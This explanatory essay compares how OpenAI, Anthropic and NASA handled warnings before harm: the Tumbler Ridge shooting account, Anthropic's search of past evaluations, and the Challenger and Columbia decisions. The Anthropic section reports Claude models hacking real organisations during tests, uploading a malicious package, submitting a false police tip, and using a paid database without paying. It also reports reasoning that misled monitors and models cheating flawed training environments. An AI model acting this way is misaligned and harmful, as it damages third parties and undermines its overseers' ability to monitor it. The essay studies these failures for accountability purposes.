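The ban probably made the case feel finished, because it was the heaviest penalty OpenAI could impose by itself and it removed the user from view. But losing a ChatGPT account does not make a person less likely to hurt anyone, and the ban left OpenAI with less information about the user.

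The user's return was the obvious reason to reopen the case. Because the user had been banned for violent content, the new account should have gone straight to the people who had debated the first one, but OpenAI failed to recognise the user. The suits filed in April dispute that OpenAI had really banned the first account, AFP (2026) reports.

Another possible trigger did not require OpenAI to know who the user was. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI told the court in December that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also said the user had complained about autumn 2025 updates and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. If the June ban took effect, that complaint must have come from the second account.

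OpenAI presents the refusals as evidence that its safeguards worked, and in part they did. But the software kept refusing requests while, by the company's own account, nobody there knew that a banned user was back. If OpenAI had required a person to review any account after, say, 20 refusals concerning violence, it might have found the second account months before the attack. The reported figures do not separate the refusals by account or show how many concerned violence, so it is impossible to tell how early such a rule would have worked.

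The policy change was a third opportunity to review the account. In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary said OpenAI had begun refining its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago." If the looser criteria were in force by January, OpenAI already had a rule that might have covered the June account, and a good reason to re-examine cases that had narrowly missed the old threshold. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. The criteria in force before the attack may have been stricter than those O'Leary describes, which draw on the company's "continued learnings."

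A company that lowers a threshold should review the cases that fell just below the old one. This would take a lot of work if it meant rereading every flagged conversation, but much less if staff had kept a list of the cases they disagreed on.

### The case against reporting more people

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. Both concerns are serious. People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a friend, and some are writing novels, describing intrusive thoughts or venting after a bad day. If they expect the company to pass their words to the police, those who most need help may stop asking for it. A visit from armed officers can also be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis.

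The number of ChatGPT users makes the problem worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that ChatGPT has 500 million users and that one in 100,000, or 5,000 people, writes something alarming enough in a year to reach senior reviewers. If five of them go on to attack someone, and OpenAI reports all 5,000, about 99.9% of the reports will be about people who do not. The real figures will differ, but OpenAI does have hundreds of millions of users, and mass killers are very rare. The April lawsuits allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands." If OpenAI did reason that way, its concern had some basis.

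The people who review these cases also have limited time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of messages and cannot keep up. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* refers to "a small team" that reviews threats to others and can ban accounts. A team like this might well prefer a high threshold for referrals, since each one takes time to prepare. It would also have little time to revisit a case that a ban had apparently settled.

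But workload does not explain the June decision very well. The warning reached about a dozen people, and they discussed it. So small a group could not have discussed thousands of accounts this way, because 5,000 a year would mean 20 discussions every working day. The cases that divided the staff were probably far fewer than those the software flagged, and OpenAI could have reported more of these disputed cases without sending the police thousands of names. It could show whether this is right by publishing how many accounts staff discuss this way each year and how many it refers to the police.

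*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for transparency about such decisions instead of more referrals. The two are compatible, and transparency should probably come first, because nobody outside OpenAI can judge where the threshold for referral belongs without knowing how many people fall on either side. But transparency alone would not have brought the June conversations to anyone able to intervene.

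There are also options between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls, which can alert parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a similar feature for adults who nominate a trusted contact. Both are designed mainly for people at risk of harming themselves. They might have been relevant here because, according to the judge in the lawsuits, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health. However, a parent can also be a target, as happened in this case.

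Whether a report would have prevented the attack is uncertain. Local police already knew Van Rootselaar, and the Journal reports that they had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. It seems somewhat more likely that a report would have made a difference than that it would have changed little, because the police knew about the guns and the mental-health crises, OpenAI knew about the violent writing, and neither knew both. An officer who did might have treated the return of the guns differently.

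### The apology, the lawsuits and the government response

In April, Altman published a letter in a local newspaper saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. Fortune (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the letter was genuine and declined to add to it. By apologizing, Altman accepted that OpenAI should have decided differently, but the public still does not know who made the original decision or how they answered the staff who objected.

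Solomon summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that they had offered no substantial new safety protocols. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened regulation if the company did not change. In the letter that followed two days later, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically check the thresholds in its automated systems. In March, Solomon said Altman had also agreed to bring Canadian experts in mental health and law into the office that assesses threats. The federal government has reconvened an expert panel on online harms, according to The Logic.

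These commitments would make a referral more likely next time, but none of those in the letter requires OpenAI to record a reviewer's dissent or to revisit a contested case after a fixed period. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the underlying problem is the lack of an independent authority, since the only people examining the safety systems profit from them.

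For now, the courts are the closest thing to such an authority. Seven families sued in April, and 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

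OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company pointed out that the police, the mental-health providers and much of the evidence about causes are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel testimony. This is a reasonable point about the attack, but OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, made the decision not to report the account.

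On 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn. A psychotherapist can have a "special duty to warn" when a patient seriously threatens someone who is easy to identify, but OpenAI said its position is different. The comparison helps OpenAI if Van Rootselaar never named a victim. The law professor Colin Doyle also told CBC News, in remarks republished by his university, LMU, that American courts are generally reluctant to hold a company responsible for someone else's independent choices.

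There is also a practical argument for OpenAI's side, which is that companies have a reason to read fewer threatening conversations if reading one creates a duty to act on it. A court or legislature could reduce that incentive by requiring a reasonable review process and judging the company on how well it followed that process, whatever the user later did. Without any duty, OpenAI can still set, interpret and change the referral threshold by itself.

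The plaintiffs have won one ruling that bears directly on the June decision. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chats entirely sealed and ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions. The two sides are still negotiating over the complete logs. Once the logs are public, outsiders can compare what the reviewers read with the threshold they applied, as long as they separate the messages sent before the ban from those sent after it. The plaintiffs will need OpenAI's internal messages to learn why its leaders rejected a report, and they are unlikely to get them if the court dismisses the cases.

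## Anthropic's search of its past evaluations in 2026

In both OpenAI cases, staff had seen a warning before the harm and decided what to do about it. At Anthropic, apparently nobody had noticed when Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April 2026. The company discovered the break-ins that July by searching old records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on the 21st.

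In a look-back like this one, a developer that learns of a new kind of failure searches its past records for earlier cases. Unlike a reopening trigger, a look-back can also find events that never produced an alert.

### The first search

Anthropic generally stores transcripts of what models write and do in its benchmark tests. On 23 July it began searching the transcripts of cybersecurity tests for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cyber evaluations before confirming any incident. By the next day they had identified three incidents, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic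 notified the affected organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two of them when it published its findings on 30 July.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open.

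The transcripts contained clear warning signs. In one exercise the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four runs, writing at some point in each that the system was real. It also came across user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. If that is right, someone who read the earliest run promptly could have prevented at least one of the later ones.

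In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. PyPI's security systems removed the package, but nothing suggests that this warning reached Anthropic. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

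Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, and that the two organisations it first reached had not detected the break-ins. By that account, the companies missed these incidents rather than dismissed them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, makes this more believable, because the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally used automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It is still unclear whether any of the six runs was sampled and, if so, whether the review raised a flag that someone closed.

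Anthropic deserves credit for searching quickly, but the speed is also a little awkward for the company, because some of this evidence had been in storage since April and took about a day to find once someone knew what to look for.

Anthropic also has not said who should have checked that the connection was closed. It writes that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is generous to Irregular and protects individual staff, but Anthropic could still say which role at which company had the job of checking. Its new practices for outside testers require someone to verify the network settings before every evaluation.

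### The transcripts the first search missed

Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts from test runs that also had internet access, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent works out where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which had also studied the OpenAI intrusion. The transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

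That model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the exercise, but the command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. A failed attempt to abort is an unusually easy signal to handle because nobody has to judge whether a target is real. A simple rule could have sent it to an engineer, but there is no indication that anyone saw it for about seven months.

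Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person more than 75 working years at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

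Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search missed nothing. A search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones, since Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. Anthropic could better estimate the share of incidents the search catches by hiding a few hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

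### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the models behave as intended), because the models had mostly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its mind. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing. It also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

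Anthropic presented its July explanation as provisional and kept investigating. If it had stopped there and closed the matter as a network fault, it would have repaired the network and left the models alone, much as OpenAI had rebuilt its package server without asking what its models had learned. Anthropic also signed an agreement allowing METR to examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Those terms are broader than OpenAI's and would let METR ask whether anyone had closed an earlier warning.

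Anthropic had already described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model. Mythos Preview, for instance, had searched for user credentials during a task. Staff had therefore seen these behaviours and thought them worth reporting, but Anthropic writes that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. It is unclear what staff did about each earlier finding, and therefore whether Anthropic dismissed the findings or merely underestimated them.

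### Flags that reviewers did dismiss

The clearest cases of dismissed warnings at Anthropic concern training. Models practise on tasks in training environments, some of which are flawed and let a model earn rewards by cheating. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides whether each flag is correct. Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long.

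By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than its reviewers could vet them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use for various problems.

Anthropic suspects that imperfections in this process may have contributed to the break-ins. This is plausible but unproven, since the company could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It must have rechecked some closed flags to learn that reviewers had wrongly closed them, but it is unclear whether it has rechecked all of them. A review aimed directly at past dismissals would apply the new criteria to every flag that reviewers closed under the old ones.

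### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further incidents, this time on ordinary websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed in an automated test to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name.

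According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, making purchases or submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. The gap is understandable because submitting a form is usually harmless, but submitting this one could have misled a murder investigation.

The tip to Philadelphia police came in at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, in what Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes as the company's own test logs. Police and several news outlets say Anthropic told the department on 7 October, but the company says 8 October. The department had not known about the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police then found it in the website's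 records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. As far as is known, nobody dismissed the tip in Philadelphia, where a filter set it aside, or at Anthropic, where it went unnoticed in a log until the company found it.

The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that delay came before Anthropic detected the incident. Anthropic then took another nine or ten days to notify the police, which it attributes to a technical review. In July, it had notified the hacked organisations within three days. Anthropic could have sent the police a short warning sooner, since they needed only the date and the name of the website to find the tip.

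| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Time unrecognised | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months | 9 September |
| Break-ins by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | April or later | 24 July | About three months or more for the earliest | 30 July |
| False tip by Haiku 4.5 | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 9 October |

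It is less clear whether anyone noticed the other actions in the October report when they happened. In one, Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. In another, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. That researcher was at least in a position to notice, but may have seen only the finished analysis. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact", and it notified every government agency involved.

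### What a look-back needs and what it cannot find

A search of past evaluations depends first on retained logs. Anthropic could find a break-in from January because it still had the transcript in August. It also still had the models, so researchers could rerun them from chosen points in the transcripts to test why they had acted as they did. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have lost the January incident, and perhaps the earliest of the others, before anyone thought to search.

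The logs also have to cover tests run by others, because a developer that searches only its own archive may miss what its models do in those tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of the institute's 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute itself found and reported this.

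Staff also need to describe the failure in terms that software can search for, and that description largely determines what they find. The July search looked for models that had reached the internet when they should not have been able to. The Philadelphia test was supposed to be online, so it would not have matched. The tip was about seven weeks old when Anthropic published the results of its much larger search on 9 September. It is unclear whether that search included the Philadelphia run. If it did, the first pass may have flagged the web address, and Claude may then have cleared the transcript because it did not look like a break-in. That would come close to a dismissal, though by software rather than a person.

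A model's written reasoning can also mislead automated reviewers. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The September search found the incident, but Anthropic already knew about it by then.

Even when software does most of the reading, people have to define the search, check the serious results and notify those affected. This takes staff away from current alerts, so a developer can't search its whole archive every time it has a new worry. A serious incident at a competitor with similar models and tests is a good reason to search all of it. Anthropic has encouraged other developers to run similar reviews.

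Transcripts also reveal little about what staff knew. They record what a model did, but not whether an engineer saw an alert about it and closed it as harmless. To find dismissed warnings, a developer would also have to search its closed alerts, incident tickets and internal messages. Anthropic's published searches covered transcripts, which is partly why it remains uncertain whether anyone had seen an earlier signal.

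### The suspension of live internet access

After finding the website incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that the company says it will keep access off until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". When access returns therefore depends on what Anthropic accepts as reliable. In the company's tests, its new tools blocked every case in the October report, but the designers already knew what those cases looked like, as was also true in OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face intrusion.

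The suspension makes sense while detection takes weeks or months, since a model without an internet connection cannot send anything to the police. However, tests without the live web are less realistic and may reveal less about how a model will behave once customers use it. The suspension also doesn't cover ordinary internal work, such as the researcher's statistics project. Anthropic is handling that work separately by moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

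## NASA's decisions before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

Official investigators of the accidents that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia published the tracking entries, memos and emails that NASA staff wrote when they closed warnings, and questioned many of the people who wrote them. Outsiders have not seen comparable records from OpenAI or Anthropic, if any exist.

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died. Earlier flights had shown the same kind of problem that led to each accident, and NASA had reviewed it, documented it and kept flying.

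### The O-ring entries

Challenger's two booster rockets were made of stacked steel segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside, with the second meant as a backup for the first. Neither the contractor, Morton Thiokol, nor NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, traced what the two organisations did when the gas began to burn the rings.

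| Date | What engineers found | What NASA recorded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First burn damage to a ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | No entry in Marshall's problem-tracking system |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed | A new classification with no reliable backup, then a waiver of the rule requiring one |
| February to March 1984 | Damage in two joints on one flight | A tracking entry, which concluded that the damage was no obstacle to further launches |
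| June to July 1985 | A first ring that had never sealed, with damage 0.171 inches deep | A launch constraint, then a waiver for each later flight |
| December 1985 to January 1986 | No solution yet | A request to close the problem, then an entry marking it closed |

The 1984 entry gave a proper reason. Thiokol had calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. The margin was only about 5%, but the entry contained a limit that later flights could prove wrong. In June 1985, a nozzle-joint ring from a later flight was found to have lost nearly twice the supposed maximum, and only the damaged backup ring had held.

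Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, this blocked further flights until someone had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not happen on the next flight. The constraint reopened the problem for review before every launch, but Mulloy could also waive it, and he did so six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

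Mulloy told the Commission that in each review, NASA checked whether the latest damage was within its "experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. But once NASA accepted damage, that damage became part of the experience base. Marshall attributed the failure of one ring to a low-pressure leak test that had let a faulty seal pass, so engineers doubled the test pressure. However, the test also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. The share of flights with damage or leakage in the nozzle joints had already risen from 12% to 56% after an earlier increase in pressure, and it now reached 88%.

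Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Commission, asked Mulloy why there had been no constraint on the field joints, which connected the booster segments. The failure of one of these joints had destroyed Challenger. She suggested that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle, it was suspect for the field joints too.

Thiokol's engineers had made a similar argument in 1985. On 31 July, Roger Boisjoly warned the company's vice president of engineering that the same failure in a field joint could cause "loss of human life." Thiokol set up a task force, but on 1 October Robert Ebeling, a manager who worked with it, began a report with the word "HELP!" and wrote that the task force was "constantly being delayed by every possible means." Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. He said so to other members of the task force but, as he later testified, "not to the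 right people." None of these memos required anyone to make a decision before the next launch.

In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, listed 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although the task force he belonged to was still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch.

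Mulloy testified that the closure was an error. He said he had rejected Thiokol's request, but the people running the system entered the closure anyway, so nobody raised the constraint at the readiness review. The dates do not quite fit, because the top-level review took place on 15 January. An 18 December entry noting Thiokol's request may already have removed the problem from the list. Either way, pressure to clear old items had given people a reason to close an unsolved problem.

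### The teleconference on the eve of launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch, with the joints at 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst leakage past a first ring in a field joint. The engineers expected cold rubber to seal more slowly, and in a teleconference that evening Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

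According to testimony to the Commission, Marshall's George Hardy said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy challenged the data and objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's team left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

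Normally, a contractor had to convince NASA that its equipment was ready to fly. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers had too little data on how the joints behaved in such cold to prove this, so the lack of data counted in favour of launching. Nobody announced that the burden of proof had changed, and Lund said he realised it only days later.

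The engineers' case was also stronger than it looked. The participants compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, and the damage seemed to occur in both warm and cold weather. By the Commission's count, all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage in the field joints, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about one in 300. This comparison is easier to think of after the accident, but NASA and Thiokol already had the data for it.

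The objections did not get far up NASA's management chain. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to take them to the next level. Late that night the two men telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but not the O-rings. The Commission found that no safety specialist had been on the teleconference because nobody had thought to invite one. At the end of the teleconference, Reinartz had asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one had spoken. The signed recommendation to launch that followed did not mention the engineers' opposition. William Lucas, Marshall's director, saw it the next morning and later cited it as a reason for not alerting anyone above him.

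### Whether the managers broke the rules

The Commission concluded that the decision process was flawed. The officials with final authority did not know about the engineers' opposition or the recent history of the joints, Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself, and Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer." According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission held that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

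For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to test for misconduct at NASA by looking for broken rules, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article about the book by the consultancy Aerossurance. After years in the archives, she concluded that most of the apparent violations had followed NASA's procedures. A waiver, for example, was a formal step with its own forms and signatures, though the word suggests a way around the rules.

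Vaughan called what happened at NASA the normalisation of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes how something anomalous "incrementally became redefined as normal." Each step was small, and somebody had approved it. Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it and judged it tolerable. When the next flight returned safely, they came to expect that amount of damage, and they judged the next, slightly worse case against that amount instead of against the original design.

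Some of the best evidence for Vaughan's view comes from the Commission's own report. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the damage. They called the lack of a good backup seal in the field joints "most critical" but advised that it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters let the flights continue. Senior officials therefore had much of the bad news, along with the reasoning that made it seem acceptable, so better communication would not have been enough.

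But the managers did not follow every rule. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme manager's level, and the Commission found that officials there did not know about this one. Normalisation also explains the waivers better than it explains the final evening, when the engineers had not accepted the risk and said so. Several senior officials testified that they would have stopped the launch had they known. Hindsight may have influenced their testimony, but Hardy had said the night before the launch that he would not overrule Thiokol. If Thiokol had maintained its objection, the launch would probably not have gone ahead.

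The disagreement matters for accountability. If the managers broke the rules, NASA could replace them or enforce the rules. But if they mostly followed the rules, their successors might make the same kind of decision, as they did 17 years later before the Columbia accident.

### How foam became a maintenance matter

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external tank. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris because the shuttle's heat shield was fragile, but foam came off from the beginning. After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) identifies photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. Staff repaired the tiles after each flight and came to treat foam loss as a "turnaround" issue, meaning maintenance between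 flights.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where the front of the shuttle was attached to the tank. In 1983, when NASA first saw that part of a ramp had come off, it declared an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant that someone had to resolve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Staff closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, although the documents for the next flight did not mention correcting the cause. In 1992, two NASA offices closed entries about another loss for different reasons. One called it an "accepted risk", meaning a danger that existed but was tolerable. The other said it was not a safety issue, and managers later confused the two classifications.

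On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam about a foot long broke off a ramp on the space shuttle Atlantis's external tank during launch and dented the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. A board chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, instead assigned the tank's managers an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. Their response was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's scheduled launch on 10 November, and the deadline was later postponed until after Columbia's flight. An action did not have to be resolved before launch or discussed at the next readiness review. The documents for Columbia's review do not mention the October strike.

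NASA did record its reasons for continuing to fly. In a slide from a review on 31 October, it noted that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known ramp losses, and concluded that the tank was "safe to fly with no new concerns (and no added risk)." Two of the supporting statements were that the design had not changed, and the Board found both wrong. Even if they had been right, the argument would have been weak, because most of the 112 flights were not known to have lost a large piece of ramp and so were little evidence of the damage such a piece could do. The three known losses were also weak evidence of safety. If each loss had a 50% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three flights survived.

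Managers also had reasons to want the launches to continue. The next flight had to bring home a space station crew before they exceeded a 180-day limit in orbit. Headquarters also wanted a station module delivered by 19 February 2004, and sent managers a screensaver counting down to the date.

### The requests for images of Columbia's wing

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and foam from a ramp on its external tank hit its left wing about 82 seconds later. Photo analysts noticed the strike the next day, but no camera had recorded a clear view of the impact. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to seek images of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. On 19 January an engineer, Rodney Rocha, asked a manager by email whether the crew would inspect the wing, and he never received an answer. The following day, the engineers assessing the damage decided that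 they needed images too.

The engineers had good reason to want images of the possible damage to Columbia. Their software had been tested on debris of up to three cubic inches, and the piece of foam that hit the shuttle was about 400 times as large. The software predicted damage deeper than the tiles. The engineers discounted that result, partly because the program had overestimated damage from small pieces, but they could not be confident in doing so without knowing exactly where the foam had hit.

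Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, told a meeting on 21 January that the strike was "not really a factor during the flight" because little could be done about it. She wanted to know whether the reasoning NASA had accepted in October was sound, since the next launch depended on it. After rereading the slides, she wrote to Dittemore, who had also attended the October review, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." NASA had used that rationale to dismiss an earlier warning and clear Columbia to fly, and the shuttle was now in orbit with a damaged wing. Ham asked for a better justification for the next flight, but she did not use her finding to seek images of Columbia.

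On 22 January, Hale's request reached the Defense Department, which began to act on it. Ham asked other managers whether anyone needed the images, found nobody who would state a firm requirement, and had the request withdrawn. Ham had not asked the damage assessment engineers, who could have explained the need. The Board counts three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

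The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers. Managers wanted evidence of a serious problem before they would ask for images, but the engineers needed the images to produce that evidence. After a similar strike in 1988, NASA had the crew of Atlantis inspect the damage with a camera on a robotic arm, but Columbia carried no arm on its last flight. The Board describes a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew, though neither was certain to work.

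### Why good paperwork did not help

NASA's files had tracking numbers, named managers, signatures and written reasons, but NASA accepted weak evidence. Each waiver allowed another flight, and NASA treated each safe return as support for the next waiver. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette." The Board later criticised NASA for relying on past success instead of testing. People in experiments also tend to find near misses reassuring.

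NASA could not have grounded the shuttle over every unexpected minor sign of damage, and 24 safe flights were some evidence that it was safe. But that evidence was limited. If each flight had a 12% chance of disaster, all 24 would still succeed about 5% of the time. None of the 24 had launched in weather as cold as that of 28 January.

A better waiver would have compared the damage with the original design instead of the last flight. For the nozzle joints, it might have read: "Sixth waiver in a row. Predicted maximum damage 0.090 inches; worst so far 0.171. Cause not eliminated." Someone could still have signed it, but it would have been harder to pass off as routine. It would also have shown whether anyone had learned something new since the previous waiver or the joints had only survived another flight. The same question applies when work restarts after a repair, as when OpenAI resumed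 its evaluations on 7 July 2026.

### Independent authority and formal dissent

After Columbia, NASA separated authority over technical standards from responsibility for cost and schedule. Its engineering, safety and medical specialists now report through their own chains of command, called technical authorities, to senior officials outside the programme. A project manager must get the agreement of the relevant authority before departing from a technical requirement. Under such a system, Mulloy should not have been able to impose a constraint and then waive it alone.

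NASA also adopted a formal dissent process. Someone who believes a decision is seriously wrong can ask higher management to review it. If time allows, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their different positions and their recommendations. The dissenter receives the manager's decision in writing and can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. The decision also becomes part of the project's record. The process keeps the objection on record and brings it to people above the original decision maker, which addresses two failures of the Challenger teleconference.

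The new arrangements were publicly tested in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off another part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew could shelter there. Discovery returned safely, though that does not prove Griffin was right. Anyone can see who made the decision, who opposed it and each side's reasons.

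### What the Starliner findings suggest

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on a test flight. Several thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule's movement. NASA brought the capsule back empty that September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

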